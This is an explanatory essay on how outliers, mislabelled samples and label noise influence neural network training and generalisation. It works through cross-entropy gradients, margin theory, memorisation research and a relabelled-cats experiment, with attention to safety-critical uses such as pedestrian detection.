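# How outliers and mislabelled samples affect neural network training, and what follows where errors are costly

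## What standard training minimises, and which samples cause trouble

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Supervised learning uses a training set of samples, each of which pairs an input, such as a camera image, with a label meant to give the correct answer. An algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps so that the network's outputs agree better with the labels. In real data, some labels are wrong, and some samples matter much more than others. The usual training method doesn't account for either problem, so in driving or medicine it can produce a network that scores well overall but still makes dangerous mistakes.

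### The average loss

A loss function turns the disagreement between an output and a label into a number. For a training set of $m$ samples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_m, y_m)$ and a network with weights $w$, average-loss training (empirical risk minimisation, in the theoretical literature) looks for the weights that make

$$\bar{\ell}(w) = \frac{\ell_1(w) + \ell_2(w) + \dots + \ell_m(w)}{m}$$

as small as possible, where $\ell_i(w)$ is the loss on sample $i$. For classifiers, which output a probability for each class, the usual loss is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.99 costs 0.01, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The penalty has no upper limit.

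An engineer wants a small loss on samples that the network was not trained on. The expected loss, or risk, is the mean loss over the whole distribution from which samples come. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows that distribution. But *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) explains that if the training samples are independent draws from the distribution, their average loss approaches the expected loss as the training set grows. With few samples, the two can differ widely unless the engineer restricts how complicated the learned function may be.

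The average is also convenient to compute with. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, point out that a few samples picked at random give an unbiased estimate of the gradient (the slope of the average loss with respect to each weight), so the algorithm can improve the network one small batch at a time without going through the whole training set for each update. An algorithm that minimised the largest loss in the training set would lose this advantage, since a random batch usually leaves out the sample with the largest loss. A single outlier can also make the result of such an algorithm meaningless.

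### Four kinds of sample

Suppose a network classifies patches of road images as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". People discussing its problem cases often conflate four different things.

A mislabelled sample is one whose recorded label is wrong. For example, an annotator might overlook a man half hidden behind a parked van and record "no pedestrian". The error is in the data before training starts.

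A misclassified sample is one that the network assigns to the wrong class. For example, an image of a woman crossing the road at dusk is correctly labelled "pedestrian", but the network outputs "no pedestrian". The error is in the network, and different weights might correct it.

An outlier lies far from the bulk of the data. A failing camera sensor might fill a frame with coloured stripes, for example.

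A rare correct sample is also unusual, but the case is real and the label is right. An example is a person crawling across the road who is labelled "pedestrian".

These categories overlap. Because the man behind the van is labelled "no pedestrian", the loss penalises the network for correctly outputting "pedestrian" and is close to zero when the network misclassifies him. The loss measures disagreement with the label, so it reflects the truth only as far as the label is correct. A mislabelled sample need not be an outlier. *Restricted Minimum Error Entropy Criterion for Robust Classification* (2019) notes that a mislabelled sample could lie near the boundary between two classes, where it does less harm, and reserves the term "label outlier" for a distinct sample with the wrong label.

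Some writers define outliers more narrowly, to exclude rare but correct samples. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) defines an outlier as a sample from outside the distribution that produced the data, such as a photograph of a dog in a set of handwritten digits, whereas an atypical sample belongs to that distribution but has low probability. The distinction matters because engineers may want to filter out outliers, but they should usually keep atypical samples and perhaps collect more of them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticises research on rare data for grouping together samples that need different treatment. Researchers who treat them all simply as hard samples risk augmenting mislabelled images and deleting correct ones. For example, an image of a lobster against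 a cluttered background calls for better feature learning or more varied training images, while a crab labelled "lobster" needs a corrected label.

Mislabelled samples and rare but correctly labelled ones are difficult to tell apart during training, since both can produce a large loss. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) explains that when a training set holds only one sample from a rare subpopulation, the algorithm has no similar samples to check its label against. Findings conflict on whether the size of the loss helps. According to the survey *Data-Centric Long-Tailed Image Recognition* (2023), one group of researchers found that wrongly labelled samples in rare classes tend to have larger losses, while another found that neither loss nor confidence separated wrong labels from right ones in those classes. To study the difference, researchers therefore have to construct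 training sets in which they know the status of every image. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) describes such sets, with 20% mislabelled, 20% atypical and 60% typical images.

Seedat and colleagues tested 13 methods that score samples by difficulty, in more than 14,000 set-ups. The methods found randomly assigned wrong labels much more easily than atypical samples, and generally did significantly worse when the share of difficult samples was high. The scores cannot show which kind of difficulty a dataset contains, so an engineer who deletes the highest-scoring tenth of a driving dataset may be removing rare but valid samples, such as crawling pedestrians.

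### Kinds of label noise

How wrong labels arise matters as much as how many there are. Researchers describe this by the probability that a sample of true class $i$ is labelled $j$.

Under symmetric noise with $K$ classes and noise rate $\delta$, a label stays correct with probability $1-\delta$ and changes to each of the other classes with probability $\delta/(K-1)$. With five classes and a noise rate of 20%, an annotator would label a cyclist as a lorry 5% of the time and as a pedestrian 5% of the time, whereas real annotators do not make these two mistakes equally often.

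Under class-dependent noise, also called asymmetric or class-conditional noise, the probability of each wrong label depends on the true class. The transition matrix $T$ lists these probabilities, with $T_{ij}$ the probability that a sample of class $i$ receives label $j$. For example, cyclists might be labelled as pedestrians 18% of the time and as lorries hardly ever. In a common test version, most of the wrong labels given to each affected class name one similar class. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) rates this as harder to learn from than symmetric noise, because the wrong labels look plausible.

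With input-dependent noise, which most papers call instance-dependent, the probability of a wrong label also depends on the individual sample. A cyclist 80 metres away in rain is more likely to be mislabelled than one who fills the frame. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, argue that simpler noise models often fail in practice because annotators make more errors on difficult samples. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) uses the term open-set noise for cases where the true class is not on the list at all, such as a deer in a dataset whose only classes are pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles.

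Islam and colleagues also tested whether the source of the noise changes how well remedies work. They degraded clean images with blur, fog, low contrast and other effects, then had a pool of classifiers label the results. In one low-contrast photograph of a dog, the fur and snout disappeared, leaving a silhouette that resembled a black cat. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, failed on some of the resulting datasets. These failures did not appear at comparable noise rates when the errors came from unreliable labellers. Classifiers supplied the labels here too, so the experiment only simulates human error, but it is evidence against judging a dataset by its noise rate alone. For example, if pedestrians make up a tenth of the data, an overall rate of 1% could mean that 1% of every class is mislabelled, or that one pedestrian in ten is mislabelled and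 every other label is correct.

### Too much influence, and too little weight

Average-loss training goes wrong in two ways, and they pull in opposite directions.

A bad sample can have too much influence on the weights. In the simplest example, which involves no network, nine sensor readings put an obstacle at 10 metres and a faulty tenth puts it at 1,000. The single estimate with the smallest average squared error is the mean, 109 metres, which is more than ten times the distance given by the good readings. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that squared error tolerates outliers whose errors average out to zero only when data are unlimited. With finite samples, the paper shows training on random batches converging badly because the gradient estimates vary so much.

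Cross-entropy has a similar weakness. A sample whose labelled class gets a probability of 0.0001 has a loss of 9.2, about as much as the combined loss of 87 samples whose labelled class gets 0.9. Such a sample pushes the model strongly towards the labelled class, which corrects an error if the label is right but moves the model in the wrong direction if the label is wrong.

A rare error, on the other hand, can have too little weight in the average. If 100 of 10,000 samples are critical, such as those showing pedestrians in a car's path, a network that gets 50 of them wrong and everything else right has an average error of 50/10,000, or 0.5%. A network that gets only 50 harmless samples wrong has the same average error. If it gets 60 harmless samples wrong instead, its error is 0.6%, and an engineer who ranks networks by average error will prefer the one that misses 50 pedestrians.

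Cross-entropy only partly fixes this, even though it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the network gives the 50 misclassified samples a probability of 0.1 for the correct class, and the other 9,950 samples a probability of 0.99. The 50 errors then contribute about 115 to the total loss, more than all the other samples together. But suppose correcting them would lower the probability on the other samples from 0.99 to 0.975. That drop would change none of the network's classifications, but it would add about 152 to the total loss. Correcting the errors would remove at most 115, so the average loss is lower if they stay.

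This trade-off arises only if the network cannot fit all its training samples at once. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler note that when some choice of weights brings every loss to zero, minimising the average and minimising the maximum have the same solution. Large networks can often fit every sample, and Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks fitted even randomised labels perfectly. Such networks may make no errors on the rare cases in the training set but still make errors on new ones, because they had few similar examples to learn from.

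Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler argue for eliminating the last few training errors. They show that when the data mix typical and rare cases, a few rare samples can be enough to learn the rare case, provided that training gets those few right. One objection is that standard bounds on the expected loss carry an uncertainty that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/m$, so pushing the training error far below that level seems to gain nothing. They reply that these are worst-case bounds and often far from tight. Their argument motivates methods that focus on the samples with the highest losses, but those samples include mislabelled ones.

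### Why a small expected loss is not enough for safety

Varshney, then a researcher at IBM, defines safety as the reduction of both risk and uncertainty for harmful events, which are those whose cost passes some threshold. Risk is the expected cost under a known distribution, and uncertainty means that the distribution itself is unknown. He argues that minimising the average loss addresses risk but not uncertainty, even if the expected loss is estimated perfectly. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) explains why.

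The usual loss measures the distance between a prediction and a label, and doesn't account for injury or death caused by an error. The training data may also come from a different distribution than the cases met in use. Even if the distribution is right, some regions of it may be so improbable that no training sample falls in them, and there the network's output depends entirely on assumptions built into its design. Averages are also reliable only over many cases, and a deployed system may meet only a few. A diagnostic model with a true error rate of 1%, used on 20 patients, has an 18% chance of making at least one error, which would put its error rate in use at 5% or more.

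In the IBM report version, Varshney and Alemzadeh divide applications into two types. "Type A" includes autonomous cars, medical robots, power grids, loan approval and parole decisions, where mistakes are severe, uncertainty is high and minimising expected loss is not enough. "Type B" includes advertising, media recommendation and spam filtering, where mistakes have minor consequences, data run to billions of samples and minimising expected loss is adequate.

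One could object that the fault lies with the choice of loss, since engineers can make it reflect how serious each error is. Varshney and Alemzadeh themselves call the explicit loss function a great advantage over other branches of engineering. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) simply multiplies the cross-entropy by a large weight for one critical class and by 1 for the others. With a weight of 100 on the critical samples in the example above, the weighted error rises from 0.5% to 25%, and the 50 mistakes contribute a loss of about 11,500, compared with the 152 that had outweighed them. Engineers can also leave training unchanged and account for the seriousness of errors when they set the decision threshold, the predicted probability above which the system brakes or raises an alarm.

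The reply is persuasive, particularly against the point about small numbers. If the costs are right and the distribution is known, minimising the expected cost is a defensible policy even for 20 patients. The outcome is more variable with so few patients, but that does not mean another model would have been a better choice. Wanting to guard against an unlucky outcome is risk aversion, which is a further value judgement. Some decision theorists would also handle an unknown distribution by adding another set of probabilities to the calculation. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge that position but keep risk and uncertainty separate.

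Quantifying the harm of each outcome remains hard. A loan or a course of treatment has few outcomes, and it is often obvious which are bad, though the applicant, the lender and society may disagree about how bad they are. For a car or a surgical robot, Varshney and Alemzadeh consider it nearly impossible even to list the outcomes, let alone quantify the harm of each. Weighting also has no effect on samples that are missing from the training set.

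Wrong labels cause a separate problem, because a class weight depends on the recorded label. A litter bin labelled "pedestrian" now counts as much as 100 ordinary samples. The annotator labelled the sample with the man behind the van "no pedestrian", so it still has a weight of 1, and training still rewards the network for missing him.

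## How a mislabelled sample changes the network's weights

### Influence

Suppose 99 measurements of a quantity are 0 and one is 1,000. Their mean is 10 and their median is 0. A value's influence is how much adding, removing or altering it changes the result. Without the 1,000, the mean and median would both be 0, so its influence is 10 on the mean and 0 on the median. If the faulty measurement were 1,000,000, the mean would be 10,000 and the median would still be 0.

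The mean and the median respond differently because they minimise different loss functions. The mean minimises squared error, whose slope grows in proportion to the error. At an estimate of 10, the 99 zeros each have an error of 10 and together pull the estimate down with a strength of 990. The odd value has an error of 990 and pulls it up just as hard. The median minimises total absolute error, whose slope is the same for small and large errors. Every value therefore pulls with a strength of 1, and the odd value cannot move the estimate away from the 99 zeros.

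The statistician Peter Huber developed M-estimation, a general way to limit a sample's influence. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* describes the method as passing each sample's loss through a second function that reduces the effect of large losses. Huber's best-known choice keeps the squared error for small errors but makes the loss grow linearly beyond a cut-off, which limits how much any one value can influence the estimate. With a cut-off of 1, the estimate in the example is 1/99, or about 0.01. Robust losses for neural networks build on the same idea.

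A neural network classifier usually adjusts its many weights to reduce cross-entropy instead of squared error, so the damage a wrong label can do depends first on the slope of cross-entropy.

### The gradient of cross-entropy

The last layer of a classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

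If the recorded label is class $c$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$. The term $-z_c$ contributes $-1$ for the labelled class and nothing for the others. So

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class (a "one-hot" label). The gradient at the outputs is simply the predicted probabilities minus the label.

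Suppose a network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 for the man half hidden behind a van. With the correct label, the gradient for the pedestrian score is $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$, so a training step raises the score slightly. With the label "no pedestrian", the gradient is $0.9 - 0 = 0.9$, so the step lowers the score and is nine times as strong. The gradient from the wrong label grows with the probability the network gives to "pedestrian".

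Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, write the gradient for all the weights of a network as

$$\nabla \bar{\ell}(w) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} J_i \,(p_i - y_i)$$

where $p_i$ and $y_i$ are the lists of probabilities and label values for sample $i$, and the matrix $J_i$ records how each score changes with each weight. The label appears only in $p_i - y_i$, so that difference is the only route by which a wrong label can affect a training step.

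Suppose a network gives 990 correctly labelled samples a probability of 0.99 for their label, and 10 mislabelled samples a probability of 0.01 for theirs. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of the labelled class has magnitude $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$ for each correctly labelled sample and $1 - 0.01 = 0.99$ for each mislabelled one. These magnitudes add up to $990 \times 0.01 = 9.9$ for the correctly labelled samples and $10 \times 0.99 = 9.9$ for the mislabelled ones, so the mislabelled 1% of the data contributes as much to the total as the other 99%.

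The balance changes as training proceeds. With two classes, and the same confidence in the true class for every sample, the totals are:

| Probability of the true class | Total pull of 990 clean samples | Total pull of 10 mislabelled samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 495 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 9.99 |

At the start, the clean samples affect the weights 99 times as much as the mislabelled ones. By the last row, the mislabelled samples affect them ten times as much as the clean ones, although the data hasn't changed.

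A few mislabelled images do little harm if the network cannot tell them apart from correctly labelled ones. Suppose 1,000 images of pedestrians all look alike, and 990 are labelled "pedestrian". The average loss is smallest when the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.99, matching its share of the labels. At that point, the weight changes from the mislabelled images exactly cancel those from the correctly labelled ones, and the network classifies all 1,000 images correctly, with slightly too little confidence. If some detail distinguishes the mislabelled images, the two groups affect partly different weights, and further training can fit the wrong labels as well as the correct ones.

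Because $p_k - y_k$ lies between $-1$ and 1, the pull on a score is bounded, even though the loss can grow without limit. If the probability of the labelled class drops from 0.0001 to 0.00000001, the loss doubles from 9.2 to 18.4 while the pull stays just below 1. In this respect cross-entropy is closer to absolute error than to squared error. The 10 mislabelled samples in the example contribute about 82% of the total loss but only half of the total pull.

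This bound doesn't apply to the wecights' gradient, because the matrix $J_i$ has no fixed limit. In the last layer, the gradient for the weights of class $k$ is $(p_k - y_k)\,h$, where $h$ holds the features that the earlier layers compute for the sample. For the same $p_k - y_k$, features ten times as large make the gradient ten times as large, so an overexposed frame or a faulty sensor could still have an outsized effect.

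The features also determine which other predictions change. After one step of size $\eta$ on the last layer, the score of class $k$ for another image with features $h'$ changes by $-\eta\,(p_k - y_k)\,h \cdot h'$. If the two images have no features in common, $h \cdot h'$ is zero and the second image's scores don't change. Other half-hidden pedestrians probably share many features with the man behind the van, so each step on his wrong label lowers their "pedestrian" scores too.

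### How one wrong label moves the boundary

It is hard to predict from a single training step where thousands of steps will lead. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) derives where they lead for linear classifiers. Such a classifier decides by the sign of a score $w \cdot x$, so only the direction of $w$ affects its classifications, not the length. The paper assumes that the data are separable, meaning that some $w$ classifies every training sample as labelled. Once training has found such a $w$, it can keep lowering the loss just by making $w$ longer, so $w$ grows without limit as the loss approaches zero but never reaches it.

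In the long run, that direction depends only on the few samples nearest the boundary. A sample's margin is its distance from the boundary on the correct side, and with cross-entropy the pull of a well-fitted sample shrinks exponentially with its margin times the length of $w$. When $w$ has length 1, a sample with a margin of 1 pulls about 2.7 times as hard as one with a margin of 2. When $w$ has length 10, it pulls about 22,000 times as hard.

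Soudry and colleagues prove that after $t$ steps

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\rho(t)$ grows so much more slowly than the first term that it stops mattering to the direction. The vector $\hat{w}$ gives the maximum-margin boundary, the one that keeps the nearest samples as far away as possible. It is the shortest vector for which every sample satisfies $y\,(\hat{w} \cdot x) \geq 1$, with labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$.

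The theorem doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct, so a small example can show what one wrong label does. Let the first feature be 1 for people and $-1$ for everything else, and let the second measure how hidden the object is, from 0 (fully visible) to 1 (barely recognisable). The training set contains any number of visible pedestrians at $(1, 0)$ and other objects at $(-1, 0)$, all correctly labelled. The maximum-margin solution is $\hat{w} = (1, 0)$, which gives zero weight to how hidden the object is.

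Adding one barely recognisable pedestrian at $(1, 1)$ with the label "no pedestrian" changes the conditions to $w_1 \geq 1$ and $-w_1 - w_2 \geq 1$. The shortest vector that meets both is $(1, -2)$. This turns the boundary by 63 degrees, and the classifier now outputs "no pedestrian" for every person whose second feature exceeds 0.5. The result in the limit is the same whether the set contains a thousand visible pedestrians or a million, because they all lie well inside the boundary or share the same margin.

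Correct labels close to the wrong one limit the damage. If the training set also has a correctly labelled pedestrian at $(1, 0.4)$, the cut-off moves from 0.5 to 0.7, halfway between that sample and the mislabelled one. If it has a correctly labelled pedestrian at $(1, 1)$, no linear boundary can fit both that sample and the mislabelled one, and the theorem no longer applies. A wrong label therefore does the most damage where there is little other data, which is the case for rare situations.

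Few training runs get close to this limit. The difference between the current direction and the final one shrinks like $1/\log t$, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The training loss falls much faster, like $1/t$, so training can appear to have converged while the boundary is still turning.

Soudry and colleagues observed similar behaviour in a convolutional network, a common type for images, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Between passes 50 and 4,000 through the data, the training error fell from 4% to zero and the error on separate validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Longer weight vectors make the network more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones. The fall in validation error helps explain why engineers keep training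 after the training error reaches zero. However, this experiment used the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels. When many labels are wrong, the same practice gives them more time to move the boundary.

It is less clear how far the theorem applies to deep networks. Soudry and colleagues extend it to a network in which only one layer is still training and the pattern of active units has settled. *Position* (2026) cites later work by Lyu and Li that covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by some factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. That work also found that margins grew in trained networks. The choice of optimiser matters too. On a toy dataset, the popular optimiser Adam had not reached the maximum-margin boundary after two million passes. Unlike a model with a straight boundary, a deep network can also bend its boundary around a single mislabelled sample,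 which might confine the damage to a small region. But in any network trained on cross-entropy, a sample's pull on the weights fades as the network fits it better.

### Networks can fit any labels

The linear theory assumes that the model can reproduce every label. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether real networks can do so when the labels are meaningless. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random class, which destroys any relation between image and label, and trained several networks with the settings they had used for the true labels. These are their results without explicit regularisation, that is, without added measures meant to discourage overfitting:

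| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers, fully connected | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the networks had learned nothing that carried over to new images. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels without regularisation and about 90% with it.

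Zhang and colleagues also show that a network with two layers and $2n + d$ weights is large enough to reproduce any labelling of $n$ samples with $d$ input values each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 103,072 weights, and the small Inception network has about 1.65 million. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

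To say how much of this is memorisation, one needs a measure for a single sample. Feldman, in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, compares networks trained with and without the sample. For an algorithm $A$, a training set $S$ and a sample $i$,

$$\mathrm{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

where $h$ is the trained network and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without sample $i$. If 95% of training runs that include a crawling pedestrian reproduce her label, and only 20% of runs without her do, the value is 0.75. Since the measure is the influence of a sample on the network's own output for it, *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, calls it self-influence.

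The expected average of this measure over the training set equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. For the small Inception network, the average is therefore roughly 0.9 with random labels and 0.14 with the true ones. So even with the true labels, the network had to see a fair number of its training images in order to classify them correctly.

### Clean patterns before noise

When some training labels are right and others wrong, a network tends to learn patterns that generalise before it fits the wrong labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with random ones. Accuracy on correctly labelled validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as the network fitted the noise.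 Over the same period, the decision boundaries became more intricate. Arpit and colleagues measured this by counting the validation images for which a tiny change to the pixels would alter the predicted class.

Experiments by Arpit and colleagues also support the view that networks learn shared patterns first. They trained 100 networks from different starting weights for one pass through the data. On real data, many images were easy for nearly all the networks and others were hard for nearly all of them. On random data, the images differed much less in difficulty. They also estimated how strongly the later loss depended on each training sample. A few samples had a large effect with real digits, whereas nearly all of them did with random data, as expected if the network has to learn each one separately.

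Liu and colleagues trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images. Later, it predicted their wrong labels instead. This is what one would expect from the table of pulls.

One theorem shows that even a linear classifier can learn from the correct labels first and memorize the wrong ones later, so this doesn't require depth. In the theorem's setting, two classes form round clouds of points in a space with nearly as many dimensions as there are samples, and a fixed share of the samples get random labels. At first the classifier fits all samples about equally badly, so each has a similar influence on the weights. The weights therefore move in the average direction of the data, which the correctly labelled majority determines. As the classifier turns in that direction,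 the clean samples' influence shrinks and the mislabelled samples' influence grows. The remaining updates are in directions unrelated to the true difference between the classes. With so many dimensions, the classifier can fit each wrong label separately, and it eventually reproduces all of them.

Engineers can exploit this order by stopping training before the network fits the wrong labels, but the theorem assumes that those labels are random and that the two classes are equally common. If annotators mislabel most half-hidden pedestrians in the same way, most labels for that kind of image are wrong, and the early gradient moves the weights towards the error. The network may also learn a rare, correctly labelled sample about as late as it learns the noise, because few other samples share its pattern.

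### Where the noise ends up

Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, trained small and large networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. They compared layers by checking whether images that were nearest neighbours in one layer's features were also close together in another's. In large networks, the hidden features were almost equally informative with clean labels and with moderate noise, but the noise affected the final scores that go into the softmax. Two large networks trained on the same noisy labels from different starting weights had nearly equivalent hidden features, but their final scores disagreed, and more so as the noise increased.

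This suggests that moderate noise mostly affects the last step, from features to classes. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes earlier work that fits this, in which only the last layers memorised wrong labels while earlier ones encoded general features. But Umar and colleagues' MNIST networks had a single hidden layer and were trained on only 4,000 images. Their result also did not hold for completely random labels, which left the hidden features less informative than those of an untrained network with random weights.

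Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave every image a second, random label and trained a small extra output layer to predict it from the network's features. The random labels trained only this extra layer, so the network learned from the ordinary labels alone. In a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained on ImageNet, the extra layer eventually predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. It predicted almost none when attached after the first block, and its accuracy increased when it was attached deeper in the network. The extra layer also failed on a network with untrained weights, which rules out the possibility that it memorised the labels by itself.

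The two results are compatible because, even without wrong labels, training produces features in the late layers that are detailed enough to single out most individual images. The last layer can then use those details to attach a wrong label to one image without changing the features much.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured how much a network's predictions reveal about the wrong labels once the true class is known. In 89 training runs on MNIST, this measure rose on the training images as the network memorised their wrong labels, but stayed near zero on new images with freshly drawn wrong labels. The network had stored individual labels without learning anything that would help predict wrong labels on other images. The measure added little to a count of the wrong labels that the network reproduced.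 The study covers only one small type of network with artificial noise.

In one condition of the experiment, replacing every label with a randomly chosen wrong class reduced test accuracy to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. A picture of a 3 could have any label except 3, and the network learned this rule and applied it to new images. Errors with a pattern can therefore affect predictions well beyond the mislabelled samples, which is a reason to worry more about consistent annotation mistakes than about random ones.

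### Whether networks need to memorise

Feldman argues that preventing memorisation would make networks worse, because memorisation does more than store errors. He treats each class as a mixture of a few common subpopulations and many rare ones. Pedestrians, for example, may be walking, pushing a pram or crawling. Many of the rare subpopulations will appear exactly once in a training set.

Such a lone sample may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of about $1/n$, in which case fitting its label probably improves accuracy on future cases of the same kind. Or it may come from a subpopulation so rare that the system will hardly ever receive another case from it, and then fitting the label gains almost nothing. One sample is not enough to determine which is true. As long as the labels are right, the best policy is to fit every lone sample, since fitting the useless ones does little harm.

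Feldman puts a number on the loss from not doing so. In his basic model, where labels are correct,

$$\text{error} \geq \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of lone samples not fitted})$$

and $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. His example has 50,000 subpopulations, with the $i$-th most common having a frequency proportional to $1/i$, and 50,000 samples. There $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the samples are the only ones of their kind. An algorithm that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum, which is about 15% for ten classes.

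The argument also applies to some wrong labels. When the training set has nothing similar to a sample, its recorded label is still the best guess if it is more likely to be right than any alternative. Feldman multiplies the penalty for not fitting the sample by $\kappa$, the margin by which the recorded label is more likely than the next most likely one. When the training set has many similar samples, the network can learn the true label from them, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm.

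The case for memorisation holds at the low noise rates that Feldman has in mind, but it could fail on a dataset with a fairly ordinary rate of wrong labels if the errors concentrate in the tail. Suppose there are two classes, 17% of the samples are lone samples, as in the example, and every wrong label falls on one of them. At an overall noise rate of 1%, about 6% of the lone samples are mislabelled and $\kappa$ is still 0.88. At 8.5%, half of them are mislabelled, $\kappa$ is zero and fitting them gains nothing. Li and colleagues also caution that the theoretical setting may not carry over to typical datasets.

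Feldman also treats all errors as equally serious. If missing a pedestrian is far worse than a false alarm, it may be wrong to accept a lone "no pedestrian" label just because it is probably right.

Feldman points to differentially private training as evidence from real networks that memorising individual labels can improve test accuracy. Private training limits how much any one sample can affect the result, which prevents this memorisation. In one comparison he cites, it lowered test accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. But private training also disturbs learning in other ways, which may account for some of the loss.

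Feldman and Zhang's follow-up study, *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), is more direct, estimating how leaving out a given training image affects accuracy on each test image. Some of the memorised images were outliers or had wrong labels, but others significantly improved accuracy on similar test images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) applied the theory to language tasks, and Li and colleagues count work on language as further support. Among samples with high self-influence, the effect on other images can help separate useful rare samples, which improve accuracy on those images, from mislabelled ones, which generally don't. However, this check requires correctly labelled test images of the same rare kind, which an engineer may not have.

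Memorised samples may also help a network with inputs that don't closely resemble them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a network can combine rare features it has memorised separately. For example, a network that has memorised one image of a person on crutches and another of a person in a reflective cape might recognise a person on crutches wearing a reflective cape.

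Becker and colleagues tested the opposite intervention by penalising features from which the extra layer could predict the random labels. With the vision transformer on ImageNet, reducing memorisation raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. With a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and far fewer images, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when the training set has few examples of each class, in line with Feldman's argument. But the two experiments used different kinds of network, which could also explain the different results.

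Together with the ImageNet result, the evidence supports the claim that some memorisation is useful when rare cases have few samples and their labels are mostly right. This is narrower than Feldman's title question might suggest. Methods that suppress memorisation to keep out wrong labels are likely to reduce accuracy most on those rare cases, since Feldman and Zhang expect a larger loss for under-represented subpopulations.

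## How training-label errors reappear as errors in use

A network that memorises a wrong label gives a wrong answer for that training sample. Whether it also makes mistakes on new inputs depends on how the wrong labels are distributed and how long training continues.

### The cats experiment

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, turned CIFAR-10 into a task with two classes, animal and object. They changed the label of 30% of the cats in the 50,000 training images to "object". Cats make up a tenth of the images, so 3% of all labels were wrong. They trained a WideResNet, a large convolutional network, to interpolation, meaning until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones.

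The network classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects, although only 3% of the training labels were wrong. The errors largely did not extend to other animals, even though the labels did not distinguish them from cats.

The best possible classifier would make neither kind of mistake. In the training set, 70% of cats are labelled "animal", so "animal" is the answer most likely to be right for any cat. The network instead gave answers for cats in the same proportions as the training labels.

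This holds at other noise rates too. Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled a share $p$ of one CIFAR-10 class as another and varied $p$ from 0 to 1. The best classifier would predict the original class until $p$ reached one half and the other class after that. The trained network's error on that class instead rose roughly in line with $p$. In another test, they kept half the labels of every class and changed 20% to one randomly chosen class and 30% to another. The network made nearly the same pattern of confusions on test images.

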